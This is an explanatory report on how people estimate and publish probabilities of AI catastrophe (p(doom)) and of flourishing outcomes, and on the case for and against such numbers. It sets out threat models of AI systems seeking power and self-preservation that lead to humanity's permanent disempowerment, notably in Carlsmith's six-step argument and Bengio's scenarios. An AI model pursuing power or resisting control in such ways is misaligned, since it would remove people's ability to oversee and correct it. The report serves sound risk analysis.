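# p(doom) and p(flourishing): publishing probabilities of AI catastrophe and of good outcomes

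## What p(doom) and p(flourishing) mean and how people came to publish them

A p(doom) is one person's probability that artificial intelligence will lead to an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. AI researchers, executives, philosophers and journalists have published such numbers since about 2023, ranging from below 0.01% to above 99%. Some people also publish a probability of a very good long-term outcome for humanity. This report calls that probability p(flourishing), since it has no settled name.

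Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, published one of the most widely read estimates in September 2026. Anthropic makes the Claude models, and alignment is the work of getting AI systems to do what people intend. Hubinger wrote on X that AI "could kill all humans" and added, "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade," according to CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*. To interpret that estimate, a reader has to know the event, the forecast window (the period the probability covers) and the condition (whatever the speaker takes as given).

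Hubinger was estimating the chance that every human dies by about 2036. Extinction in 2040 would not count towards his 10%, and neither would a future in which people survive under permanent AI rule, although that would be an existential catastrophe. In a follow-up post, which Hindustan Times' *'We really believe AI could kill all humans'* reproduces, he called the risk from present models low and said he was worried about superintelligence, AI far more capable than the best humans in nearly every field, arising from AI systems that improve themselves. He did not make his estimate conditional on anything, so it already includes a guess about whether superintelligence arrives in time. If he gives that an even chance, and sees little danger without it, he must put the risk from superintelligence itself above 20%. If he thinks it nearly certain, that risk need only be a little over 10%. The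 posts do not show which he meant.

### Credences, conditions and timelines

A p(doom) is a credence, a probability that expresses how strongly a person believes something, rather than a measured frequency. An insurer can count past house fires, but there are no past encounters with machines smarter than people to count, as Yoshua Bengio concedes in *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*. Bengio won the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, for his part in developing deep learning.

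One person can hold two such numbers. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared that award and later won a Nobel Prize, personally put the risk at "more than 50 percent" in 2024, according to If Anyone Builds It's *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*. When he gave weight to other experts' views, his estimate fell to between 10% and 20%. Both are honest estimates, and a newspaper can report either as "Hinton's p(doom)".

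A conditional probability, written P(A|B), is the probability of A given that B holds. Paul Christiano, a board member of the OpenAI Foundation, gave an example in a 2026 lecture series. He thinks the chance of an AI takeover would be something like a coin flip if people built AI as fast and as easily as they could (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026, *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*). He hopes people will do better than that, so this estimate is not his forecast of what will happen.

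An unconditional estimate averages over the possibilities, including whether AGI arrives and how people respond to it. AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most of the cognitive work people do, though writers draw the line in different places. For a fixed window the averaging looks like this:

P(doom) = P(AGI) × P(doom | AGI) + P(no AGI) × P(doom | no AGI)

Most people who publish a p(doom) treat the last term as close to zero. Someone who gives AGI a 50% chance of arriving within the window, and doom a 40% chance if it does, then has an unconditional estimate of 20%. This person could accurately give either 40% or 20% as their p(doom).

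The first factor depends on the person's timelines, meaning their probability distribution over the date AGI arrives. Before ChatGPT, Bengio expected human-level AI to take decades or centuries. By mid-2023 he was 90% confident that it was 5 to 20 years away.

The event also needs a careful definition. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) separates catastrophic risks, which affect roughly a tenth of the world's population or more but allow eventual recovery, from existential risks, which do not allow recovery. Its existential category covers extinction, the permanent disempowerment of humanity, and a totalitarian regime that nobody can ever remove. The website If Anyone Builds It, which accompanies a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, defines p(doom) as the probability of "human extinction or similarly disastrous outcomes". People giving a p(doom) under this definition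 must decide for themselves which outcomes are "similarly disastrous".

### Bengio's calculation

Few people show how they reached their number. Bengio did in a July 2023 interview with Australia's ABC News, where he said he "got around, like, 20 per cent probability that it turns out catastrophic". His inputs included a 50% probability that AI would reach human-level capabilities within a decade, and a more than 50% probability that AI, or people using it, would then turn the technology against humanity at scale.

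Multiplied together, those come to 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, and "more than 50%" pushes the product higher still. So the two inputs give roughly his 20% but not exactly. A longer version of the reasoning, which Bengio, in *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks*, sets out as a poll for experts, may account for the difference. It has four statements:

- A: within 10 years, people will know how to build a superhuman AI at a cost that a midsize company can afford.
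- B: given A, someone will deliberately instruct such an AI to do something catastrophic.
- C: given A, someone will instruct it in a way that makes it autonomous and dangerously misaligned, for instance with a strong goal of preserving itself.
- D: given A, and given B or C, existing defences will protect humanity.

The risk is then approximately

P(A) × [1 − (1 − P(B)) × (1 − P(C))] × (1 − P(D))

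where each of the last three probabilities carries the condition given in its statement. The square bracket is the chance that at least one of B and C happens, worked out as 1 minus the chance that neither does. Suppose A has a probability of 0.5, B and C have 0.3 each, and D has 0.2. The bracket comes to 1 − 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.51, just over the 50% of the interview, and the whole product to 0.5 × 0.51 × 0.8 = 0.204. Bengio did not publish these inputs. They only show that a one-in-five chance of the defences holding is enough to bring 25% down to 20%.

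Writing out the chain also makes its assumptions easier to see. The formula treats B and C as independent once A has happened. If carelessness tends to produce both, the chance of at least one is smaller. With complete overlap, the bracket falls from 0.51 to 0.3 and the answer from 20% to 12%. The ten-year limit applies only to A, knowing how to build the system, so the catastrophe could come later. All four statements also assume "no structural and relevant regulatory change in our society", so the result is an estimate of the risk if the status quo continues. Bengio remarks that restricting access to such systems by a factor of 1,000 would lower the overall probability by almost as much.

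Bengio also counts a broad range of harms as catastrophic, including severe damage to human rights and democracy as well as the death of a large fraction of humanity. His 20% can't be compared with Hubinger's 10% without a lot of adjustment.

### What a low p(doom) leaves open

Some futures are neither an existential catastrophe nor flourishing. With these middle outcomes included, the possibilities are complete, and for any one person

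p(doom) + p(flourishing) + p(middle outcomes) = 1

A person can have both a low p(doom) and a low p(flourishing). Someone with a p(doom) of 5% gives the other two outcomes a combined probability of 95%, which could be 90% for a wonderful future and 5% for a mediocre one, or the other way round.

Grey and Segerie describe one candidate for the middle, which they call ikigai risk, after the Japanese word for a purpose in life. People are safe and materially comfortable, but AI is better than they are at art, research and everything else, and nothing feels worth doing anymore. Another candidate is a world in which AI achieves less than expected and life remains the mix of good and bad it is now. The borders are partly a matter of judgement. Someone who regards the loss of purpose as a drastic and permanent loss of human potential will count that future as doom, which raises their p(doom) without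 changing what they expect to happen.

The rule holds only when all the terms share the same condition and time period. Subtracting Hubinger's figure from 1 gives the probability that AI will not have killed everyone by 2036. That remainder includes worlds where AI kills everyone in 2045 and worlds where people live on with no say over their future. Flourishing concerns the long term, so nobody can derive its probability from a ten-year extinction estimate.

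### From a forum comment to the evening news

The earliest known use of "p(doom)" seems to be a May 2009 comment by the programmer Tim Tyler on LessWrong, a web forum about rationality and the risks of AI. People there, and later AI researchers, used it as shorthand. People were also giving numbers before the recent publicity. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, gave a LessWrong interviewer a range of 5% to 50% in 2011, and the philosopher Toby Ord, in his book *The Precipice* (2020), put the risk of existential catastrophe from AI over the coming century at one in ten. Ord warned that each of his estimates could be too high or too low by a factor of three.

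The term spread in 2023, after OpenAI released GPT-4 in March. Hinton left Google that spring and began to warn of AI's dangers. Bengio has said that over the same months he went from looking for ChatGPT's failures to doubting the direction of his life's work. By December the *New York Times* was introducing p(doom) to its business readers as a grim new metric.

General news outlets began covering p(doom) in September 2026. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic who had earlier worked at OpenAI, resigned and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". His post drew over 110 million views, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), and Hubinger's estimate was a reply to it. Samuel Marks, a colleague of Hubinger's, also commented, but he referred to a broader event, "human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)", and gave no percentage, according to International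 Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits*. Some weeks later, the mathematician Timothy Gowers wrote in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (2026) that some circles do not consider a 30% chance of AI killing everyone within five years an extreme position. He specified that he meant only extinction.

### Ten published estimates

The estimates below run roughly from low to high. "Blank" marks a part that the speaker, as quoted, left unstated.

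| Person | Date | Estimate | Event | Condition | Window |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yann LeCun | April 2024 | under 0.01% | AI wipes out humanity | blank | blank |
| Toby Ord | 2020 | 10% | existential catastrophe from AI | none (unconditional) | coming century |
| Geoffrey Hinton | September 2026 | 10% "not an unreasonable estimate" | AI kills all humans | blank | a decade |
| Evan Hubinger | September 2026 | over 10% | AI kills all humans | blank | next decade |
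| Yoshua Bengio | July 2023 | about 20% | it "turns out catastrophic" | no relevant regulatory change (from his FAQ) | 10 years, for the first step only |
| Dario Amodei | September 2025 | 25% | things go "really, really badly" | blank | blank |
| Alex Turner | October 2026 | one in three | AI kills humanity without instructions to do so | "depends on what we do next" | 10 years |
| Geoffrey Irving | October 2026 | about 50% | everyone dies because of smarter-than-human AI | blank | blank |
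| Geoffrey Hinton | 2024 | over 50% (his own view) | "the existential threat" | blank | blank |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky | 2025 | no percentage in the book; over 95% in circulating lists | everyone dies | someone builds superhuman AI with present methods | blank |

The technology site TechRadar reported that LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, thought an AI catastrophe less likely than an asteroid wiping us out. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave his estimate to Axios. Turner, a former Google DeepMind researcher, spoke at a conference in New Delhi. According to NDTV's *1 In 3 Chance AI Will Kill Humanity In 10 Years*, he was describing what happens "if we keep creating AI the way we are doing", which sounds like a condition, but he may have meant it as a forecast. In September 2026, Hinton agreed with a figure already in the news, and he told the BBC in the same interview that "nobody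 knows how to estimate it", according to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*.

Lists of p(doom) figures circulate widely online, but they are a poor substitute for the original statements. One list gives Holden Karnofsky a p(doom) of "10–90%". In 2022 Karnofsky, then a leading funder of AI safety work, discussed a scenario in which transformative AI arrives very soon, and wrote that he had little sympathy for anyone who put the odds of an AI takeover below 10% or above 90%. He was ruling out confident answers, and only for that scenario. The same list dates Legg's 2011 answer to May 2025.

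Irving, until recently chief scientist of the UK's AI Security Institute, also appears in lists with a conditional estimate of 50% if someone builds superintelligence. Irving (2026), in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, states no such condition. He writes that there is "about a 50% chance we all die" because of the development of such systems, and that what people do over the next two to ten years will decide the outcome. For a reader who thinks there is a 70% chance that anyone builds superintelligence, the conditional estimate implies an overall risk of about 35%, rather than the 50% in his essay. Irving does not claim that his figure is precise. He had earlier said 10% to 90% and then decided that the honest course was to take the middle, if he is quoted correctly in Glavred's *Угроза полного уничтожения человечества*, a Russian-language summary of a story in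 the British *Express*.

Yudkowsky's entry is the hardest to fit into a table of percentages because his claim is conditional. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his book with Soares, argues that building superhuman AI would kill everyone, but it gives no probability that anyone will build it. A reader who accepted the book's whole argument but expected governments to stop anyone from building such an AI could publish a low p(doom).

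## The case for publishing a number

Most people who publish a p(doom) admit that it is rough but argue that withholding it is worse. Anyone who warns of a "significant risk" has some probability in mind, however vague. If the writer keeps it private, each reader guesses a different number, and nobody can later tell whether the writer's view has changed.

### Words that hide disagreement

In March 1951 a board of US intelligence officials told policymakers that an attack on Yugoslavia that year "should be considered a serious possibility". A few days later the head of the State Department's planning staff asked one of the board's members, Sherman Kent, what odds they meant. Kent said about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack, which startled the official, who had taken the phrase to mean much lower odds. Kent then asked the rest of the board, and the lowest answer was about 20 to 80 and the highest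 80 to 20, as he recalled in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964). They had all worked on the sentence and agreed to it without noticing that they disagreed about whether an attack was likely.

Kent drew up a table that gave ranges of odds for five phrases. "Probable" meant 75%, give or take about 12 points, and "almost certainly not" meant 7%, give or take about 5. Some colleagues laughed at it, others objected that it gave language a bogus precision, and his efforts did not prevail, according to the introduction to a later online edition of the essay. A companion survey by Wark, in *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, found general agreement about "probable" but much disagreement about other expressions.

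Kent also noticed that his table labels a 30% chance "probably not", even though a 30% chance of something important is highly significant. A reader told only that it is improbable will take it less seriously than the writer intended. Similarly, calling Bengio's p(doom) of 20% "unlikely" would be accurate but would mislead most people.

*In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities*, a 2024 post by Scott Alexander on his blog Astral Codex Ten, makes the same case with space travel. Alexander imagines an expert who reports that people are "very unlikely" to reach Mars by 2050. Reaching Pluto or the Andromeda galaxy by then is also very unlikely, but the three are nowhere near equally unlikely. The expert could invent finer phrases and hope that everyone ranks them the same way, or she could say 5%. "Unlikely" covers both 5% and 25%, but space agencies would plan differently for each.

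Kent made one exception, for cases where the evidence was too thin to support any odds. In those cases he wanted analysts to write only "possible", with no adjective. Critics who think the evidence on AI catastrophe is that thin can therefore also cite him.

### What vague words cost in accuracy

Finer gradations of probability are useful only if they carry information. *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2018) tested whether they do, using 888,328 forecasts about world politics that 1,832 people made in tournaments run for a US intelligence research agency between 2011 and 2015. The 380 questions included whether North Korea would test a nuclear bomb before a given date.

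The researchers scored each forecast with the Brier score, which measures the squared gap between the forecast and what happened, so lower is better. Someone who gives an event 60% scores 0.16 if it happens and 0.36 if it doesn't. They then rounded every forecast to the midpoint of a band, to imitate vaguer language, and scored it again. Two bands correspond to saying "we believe it will" or "we believe it won't", three to low, medium and high confidence, and seven to a scale of phrases like Kent's.

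With two bands, every forecast below 50% becomes 25%. A forecaster who gave 5% to something that didn't happen would score 0.0025 without rounding and 0.0625 with it, which is 25 times worse.

| Forecasters | Two bands | Three bands | Seven equal bands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 31.4% worse | 11.8% worse | 1.9% worse |
| Untrained people working alone | 15.0% worse | 5.9% worse | 0.5% worse |
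| Trained people working in groups | 48.6% worse | 17.8% worse | 3.3% worse |
| Superforecasters | 562.0% worse | 236.1% worse | 40.4% worse |

These are averages, and a few extreme cases inflate the superforecasters' row. Their median losses were 142%, 55% and 10%. Superforecasters are people with a proven record of accurate forecasts, here the top 2% in each year's tournament.

The results strongly support using numbers over phrases like "serious risk", but offer much less support for arguing over whether a p(doom) is 23% or 25%. On a deliberately cautious measure, the average superforecaster could reliably divide the probability scale into about 11 bands, each roughly nine percentage points wide.

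It is also unclear how well the findings apply to AI. The average forecast was made 76 days before its question closed, and Friedman and colleagues write that they cannot use their data to describe forecasts that look several years ahead. Many p(doom) figures also fall below 14%, in the lowest of the seven bands. Rounding within that band reduced superforecasters' accuracy by a median of 32%, but it slightly improved the median score for forecasters as a whole. The difference between 2% and 10% may therefore be much more informative from some people than from others.

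### Probabilities for things that happen once

A deeper objection is that probabilities are frequencies of repeatable events, like draws from an urn, and a credence about AI catastrophe isn't based on any such frequency.

Alexander answers that a probability describes how likely an outcome is, and that how much the speaker knows is a separate matter. You would give heads a 50% chance on a fair coin, and also on a coin you know is biased when you have no idea which way, even though you know much less about the second coin. Ordinary language works the same way. A philosopher who has studied religion for decades and a teenager who has thought about it for two seconds can both say "I'm not sure" about God. A listener who wants to know how much thought went into an answer can ask.

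Alexander also points to Samotsvety, a team of top forecasters. Events to which they give a 17% chance happen about 17% of the time, and a client who uses their numbers will do better than one who picks numbers at random. Alexander sees no reason not to call such useful numbers probabilities, though he would accept another name. But a team earns that trust by answering many questions whose outcomes become known, and no one has such a record on AI catastrophe.

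Alexander's argument is weakest where he writes that a person with zero knowledge should give a 50% chance to AI destroying the world. That works for the biased coin because nothing distinguishes heads from tails. "AI destroys the world" and "AI does not" are not interchangeable, and someone who divided the future into three outcomes could just as well start from a third. This flaw matters little, since Alexander goes on to say that nobody is really in that position. People know that most technologies don't destroy the world, and that AI is more likely to do so than a new way of cracking walnuts. He accepts that people should be less confident in their AI numbers than in a weather forecast, but he thinks a number is still the clearest way to express a tentative opinion.

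A decision can depend on a probability even when the person making it refuses to give one. Friedman and colleagues argue that nobody can logically support a high-stakes decision without believing that success is likely enough for the expected benefits to outweigh the expected costs. Suppose a government could remove the risk from AI for 1% of what a catastrophe would cost. If it weighs only those two costs and declines, it is acting as if the probability were below 1%. This gives only an upper limit, and real decisions involve other considerations. Still, an official who declines while calling the risk unknowable makes the same choice as one who estimates it at 0.5%, and stating the estimate lets others dispute it.

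Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher then at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, published his estimate mainly to communicate his best guess and make disagreement more productive. He asked readers to hold the numbers "very lightly".

Some people use expert numbers to end an argument. In Alexander's view, "Yoshua Bengio's p(doom) is 20%" is like "climatologists believe global warming is real" in that both point to reasons the listener can go and read. Carlsmith was more cautious about that comparison, writing in reply to comments on *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* that he did not think AI safety researchers were in a position like that of the UN's climate panel, which has established models and a well-understood mechanism to draw on.

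### Carlsmith's six steps

Like Bengio, Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, multiplied a chain of conditional steps. He considered one kind of catastrophe, in which AI systems with the wrong objectives take power from people. His argument has six premises, all with a deadline of 2070:

1. It becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as science and strategy, that make and carry out plans, and that understand what gaining power would let them do. (65%)
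2. There are strong incentives to build and deploy such systems. (80%)
3. It is much harder to build systems that would never seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would, but that still look attractive to deploy. (40%)
4. Some deployed systems do seek power in unintended ways and cause great harm, say over $1 trillion of damage. (65%)
5. This power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity. (40%)
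6. That disempowerment is an existential catastrophe. (95%)

The product is 0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95, or about 5%. In May 2022 Carlsmith added a note that his estimate had risen to more than 10%.

The sixth step involves a value judgement. If the AI systems that took over went on to create a good future, the loss of human control might be much less bad than it seems. Carlsmith discusses this possibility and gives it little weight.

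Readers can use the list of premises to find where they disagree. Someone who accepts every figure except the third, and puts that at 80%, gets about 10%. Rohin Shah, a safety researcher, filled in his own numbers without looking at Carlsmith's and got 3%, which he later raised to about 4%. He explained in the Alignment Newsletter that he was more optimistic about possible remedies. Without the separate premises, the two men would have known only their totals, 5% and 4%. The premises have also helped people organise evidence. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023), for example, includes a table that matches its claims to Carlsmith's.

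The multiplication makes the answer look firmer than it is. When Carlsmith used low and high values for every step, the result ranged from about 0.1% to about 40%. He wrote in the discussion of his draft report that his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and which considerations he had in mind.

### Why long chains mislead

If ten steps lead to an outcome and each has a probability of 80%, multiplying the probabilities gives 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%, so the outcome seems unlikely even though every step seems likely. That 11% is the probability of the outcome only if each 80% is conditional on the earlier steps having happened and there is no other way to reach the outcome.

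Estimators often break the first rule by accident, because it is hard to imagine nine steps having happened and then think afresh about the tenth. Suppose that controlling advanced AI is either hard or easy, with an even chance of each. If it is hard, every step towards catastrophe has a 98% probability. If it is easy, every step has a 62% probability. Someone who considers the steps one at a time will give each of them 80%, the average, and arrive at 11%. The true probability of all ten is

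0.5 × 0.98¹⁰ + 0.5 × 0.62¹⁰ ≈ 41%

Each step that happens is evidence that the problem is hard, which makes the next step more likely. By the tenth step, the correct conditional probability has risen to about 97%. One commenter on Carlsmith's draft recommended looking for such a common cause and reasoning about it directly.

Breaking the second rule leaves out other routes to catastrophe. If the ten-step chain has a probability of 11%, and some other route has a 10% chance of causing catastrophe when the chain fails, the total is about 20%. Carlsmith's premises leave out an AI that somebody deploys even though it isn't attractive to deploy, or one that researchers build out of curiosity. He thought scenarios outside his list might add a percentage point or two to his 5%. His estimate also covers only the risk from AI systems that seek power, so a p(doom) that includes human misuse of AI should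 be higher.

The choice of what to put in the chain also affects the estimate. In *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, the forecaster Eli Lifland objected that the report asks how people might fail to avoid a catastrophe, rather than how they might reach a state in which catastrophe is extremely unlikely. He thought this framing could pull estimates down, and compared his worry to one of Nate Soares's. Soares thought it might be more natural to treat the risk as disjunctive, meaning that any one of several failures is enough. For example, if survival requires ten things to go right, and each has an 80% chance given the ones before it, the probability of survival is about 11% and the probability of doom is about 89%.

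Carlsmith took these criticisms seriously but saw no reason to stop breaking the estimate into steps. Without steps, it is easy to overlook how many things have to happen. Someone who simply puts the chance of AI takeover at 30% may be picturing one vivid story and forgetting that companies must build the systems, that the systems must seek power, and that they must beat every attempt to stop them. One forecaster in the discussion said that breaking questions down helps in geopolitics because people tend to overestimate the chance that something dramatic happens. This forecaster had never used a chain of more than four steps, and added that lists of alternative routes can mislead too, because several stories that each sound fairly plausible can add up to an unjustified near-certainty.

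As a check, Carlsmith added an appendix that restates the argument with fewer premises, and in terms of what would have to be true for the catastrophe not to happen. If the short and long versions give very different probabilities, the estimator has made a mistake in at least one of them.

### How eleven claims became 2.76%

Liron Shapira, who hosts a show of debates about AI doom, collected eleven claims that people use to reject the idea. In *My P(doom) is 2.76%. Here's Why*, the blogger Liam Robins (2025) gave most of them a probability. He put 15% on the claim that AGI won't arrive by 2040, 30% that intelligence brings moral goodness, 20% that people would stop a misaligned AGI, 50% that the most powerful AI won't try to conquer the universe, and 20% that researchers will learn to align superintelligence.

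The claims alone gave him 30.63%, not 2.76%. He combined them in a flowchart. Multiplying the chances that the objections fail would have given about 18%. The flowchart presumably also includes futures in which people solve alignment and things still go badly, to which he gave a 20% chance. That would be an example of the second route that a single chain leaves out.

He then lowered the figure three times. He multiplied it by 0.75 because past predictions of doom have failed, by 0.2 because superforecasters think the risk is tiny, and by 0.6 because AI developers and senior officials behave as if they expect to be fine:

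0.3063 × 0.75 × 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.0276

Robins calls these multipliers Bayes factors. A Bayes factor measures how much more probable a piece of evidence is if a claim is true than if it is false, and it should multiply the odds, not the probability. A probability of 30.63% is odds of about 0.44 to 1. Multiplying by all three factors gives odds of 0.04 to 1, a probability of about 3.8%. That is close to his answer, but a reader pointed out in the comments that no argument about AI could have pushed his answer above 9%, because the three factors multiply to 0.09. Applied to the odds, the same factors would have lowered a baseline of 99% only to about 90%.

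The factors also have the same problem as long chains. Superforecasters presumably know that past predictions of doom have failed, and that may be part of why they think the risk is tiny. Counting both their estimate and the failed predictions at full strength uses some of the same evidence twice.

Robins's post nevertheless shows why publishing is useful. He admits that several of his inputs rest on "vibes", but because he wrote them down, readers could challenge specific ones within days. A government official told him to discard the evidence from officials, who in the commenter's experience know much less than Robins assumed. Another reader found that the study behind his superforecaster figure had deliberately recruited people who were sceptical about AI risk. Robins also reported cutting his probability that AI would be aligned with human interests by default from about 60% a year earlier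 to 40%, after Anthropic and OpenAI published evidence of misaligned behaviour in their models. If he had written only that he had moved from "probably" to "probably not", readers would have learned much less about how far the evidence had shifted him.

### Hinton's two answers

Much of the gap between 30.63% and 2.76% comes from deferring to other people. Forecasters use "independent impression" for a belief that isn't adjusted for what others believe, and "all-things-considered view" for one that is. Hinton's independent impression in 2024 was over 50%, and his all-things-considered view was 10% to 20%.

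He could have reached the second answer without finding a flaw in his reasoning. If he took a simple weighted average and believed other experts were at about 5%, ending up at 15% would mean giving his own opinion a little under a quarter of the weight. That is a large concession for someone with his standing in the field, but a reasonable one if he thinks the others have studied the question as carefully as he has.

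The adjusted figure is the better guide to action because it uses more information, but it is a poor answer to give in a survey. If three researchers' own estimates are 50%, 10% and 6%, and each moves halfway towards the 22% average before answering, they report 36%, 16% and 14%. The average hasn't changed, but the gap between highest and lowest has halved, so a reader will see more agreement than there is. Someone who then adjusts their own view towards those answers counts the group's opinion twice.

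Adjusting also requires deciding whose opinion to count. People who think AI is dangerous are more likely to go into AI safety, so the average estimate in that field may be too high. But another commenter on Carlsmith's draft observed that if some people notice warning signs sooner, those early arrivals could be the ones to trust. People also face social pressure. Someone in the same discussion complained that people who privately believe 25% or 70% look for reasons to say something between 1% and 10%, so that they don't sound like cranks. Carlsmith replied that exaggerating a risk for the sake of caution is also a danger.

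A reader told Robins that he should have opened with both of his numbers, about 31% before the adjustments and 2.76% after them. The first of the three adjustments, for failed predictions of doom, concerns history rather than other people's opinions, so it belongs in his independent impression. Keeping it and removing the other two puts that impression at about 23% by his own method.

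## The case that the numbers are too unreliable to guide policy

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that governments should not act on estimates such as Bengio's 20% or Carlsmith's 10%. Arvind Narayanan is a professor of computer science at Princeton, and Sayash Kapoor was his doctoral student when they wrote the essay. They republished it in autumn 2026 with a new introduction, in which they call the newer estimates no more rigorous than the old ones.

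Narayanan and Kapoor argue that if two academics announced an 80% chance of aliens landing on Earth within ten years, everyone would ask for their evidence. They think people forget to do this with AI because most risk percentages come from some tested method, so a percentage looks more solid than a claim made in words. They argue that a forecaster can convince a sceptic only by pointing to past cases, deducing the answer from a reliable model, or asking for trust in their own judgement, and that all three fail for extinction from AI.

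### Past cases

An insurer estimates a driver's accident risk from the records of similar drivers. Such a set of similar past cases is called a reference class. The insurer has to choose the class, which could be drivers in the same city or only those of the same age with the same type of car. Narayanan and Kapoor suggest that the estimate might vary by 20% depending on this choice, which an insurer can tolerate.

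Choosing past cases to base a forecast on is harder in politics. When Greece seemed likely to leave the eurozone in 2015, no country had ever done so. Philip Tetlock, the psychologist whose research gave superforecasters their name, pointed out that forecasters could still look at failed negotiations, countries withdrawing from international agreements, or forced currency conversions. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that such comparisons help with geopolitics. For AI extinction, people have tried comparisons with animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that cause mass deaths. None of these involves people building a machine smarter than themselves or losing control of one, which are the main things a forecaster needs to estimate.

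*A case for nuanced risk assessment*, a 2024 reply by a product manager at the forecasting site Metaculus, points out that other serious risks have no clear reference class either. Countries have used nuclear weapons in only one war. James Acton, who wrote about nuclear escalation for Metaculus, thought forecasting their use today was still worth trying, though he compared it to predicting a modern US presidential election from only the elections before 1804.

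The reply also describes a forecast that went well, on a question Metaculus posted in December 2021 about whether Russia would invade Ukrainian territory before 2023. Within four days 100 people had answered, and their combined forecast was 34%. It rose to 45% by 28 January 2022. On 9 February Al Jazeera published an article headlined "No, Russia Will Not Invade Ukraine", and two days later the forecast jumped to 70%. The invasion began on 24 February.

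Before Russia invaded Ukraine, anyone who followed the percentages was better prepared than someone who believed the headline. But this doesn't answer Narayanan and Kapoor, who already accept forecasts about wars. Russia had attacked Ukraine before, its troops were visibly gathering at the border, and the outcome was known within eleven weeks. Nuclear escalation is a closer comparison to AI catastrophe. Governments spend heavily on preventing nuclear war without a usable frequency for it, so a missing reference class is no reason to ignore a danger. This doesn't show that they need a percentage, since they can plan around the ways a crisis might escalate.

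### Models

A good model can replace past cases as the basis for a probability. In a Sherlock Holmes story that Narayanan and Kapoor cite, Holmes announces a two-thirds chance of catching a man because he has worked out that the man is searching six busts of Napoleon for a hidden jewel. Real cases are rarely this simple, but asteroid impacts come close. Scientists have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate from them to large ones that nobody has seen. Data from nuclear tests help them calculate how big an impact would raise enough dust to darken the sky and ruin agriculture.

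Extrapolation is much less reliable when people are involved. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, the blogger titotal extrapolated from a study of over 13,000 terrorist attacks across 50 years. The death tolls followed a power law, meaning that attacks became rarer by a constant factor with each tenfold increase in deaths. Extending this pattern to the whole human population gave a 3 in a billion chance that terrorists would cause extinction in the next 50 years.

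titotal advises readers not to take this result very seriously. The data cover three orders of magnitude and the extrapolation adds seven more. The exponent, which sets how quickly large attacks become rarer, also varied between 1.5 and 3 over the period. Across seven orders of magnitude, raising it by 1 makes the answer ten million times smaller.

AI forecasters have no equivalent of the physics used to predict asteroid impacts or the records of thousands of past attacks. Some have estimated how much computing power AGI would need by assuming that it must perform about as many computations as a human brain. Narayanan and Kapoor find that assumption far weaker than those in the asteroid calculation, and the estimates don't address whether people could control AGI. Carlsmith's six-step argument is also structured like a model, but its inputs are his own judgements.

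A reader's comment under the essay also argues that AI risk, unlike asteroid risk, has no baseline. Astronomers can estimate the chance of an impact if nobody does anything, and a government can then ask how much a deflection mission would help. The danger from AI exists only if people build the systems, and companies make their products more controllable as a normal part of selling them. The commenter concludes that probabilities are useless for AI, but that is too strong, because a forecaster can compare two clearly specified policies, as Bengio did when he considered restricting access to dangerous systems.

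### Judgement and track records

Without past cases or a model, forecasters have to rely on judgement. Narayanan and Kapoor call the resulting estimates "feelings dressed up as numbers". They examined the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which they consider the best exercise of its kind. The median AI expert in the tournament put the probability of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. The participants' written reasons contained speculation of the sort anyone might offer, such as that an AI might cool the planet to make computers run faster and accidentally kill everyone, or that it might look for resources in space and leave the Earth alone.

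In Doom Debates' *P(Doom) Estimates Shouldn't Inform Policy??* (2024), Liron Shapira, the debate host whose list of claims Robins used, dismissed Narayanan and Kapoor's essay as a misunderstanding of Bayesian epistemology, which treats probabilities as degrees of belief. This reply doesn't address their objection, which is that these particular estimates lack support and that governments might act on them. They largely agree with Scott Alexander that a unique event can have a probability. *We're all going to die?*, a political scientist's post from autumn 2026, similarly argues that a p(doom) creates "an illusion of precision" if people read it like lottery odds, but is acceptable if everyone understands it as a level of confidence.

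People can reasonably trust a forecaster who gives no reasons but has often been right about similar events. Someone who predicts elections accurately has not shown any skill at predicting alien landings, and Narayanan and Kapoor think AI extinction is just as far from anything forecasters have practised on.

They also argue that ordinary scores fail to detect people who exaggerate small risks. Suppose two forecasters know the true probability of every event. One always reports it, while the other never goes below 1%, even for a one-in-a-million event. If the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the two differ on only 1% of questions, and the expected difference in their Brier scores on any of those is at most 0.0001. Chance can easily hide such a small difference, so being 95% sure that the better forecaster comes out ahead would require around a trillion questions with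 Brier scores, or a hundred million with a logarithmic score.

Narayanan and Kapoor overstate the problem when they conclude that exaggerating rare risks is "simply empirically undetectable". Their calculation compares overall scores on two different sets of questions, most of them about events that aren't rare. Exaggeration is much easier to detect by looking only at a forecaster's 1% answers. If she gives 1% to 300 unrelated events and none of them happens, her number was probably too high, because the chance of that at a true 1% is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. A test like this could reveal that someone exaggerates the risk of coups or epidemics, but not whether the same person exaggerates the risk from AI, so the point about alien landings still holds.

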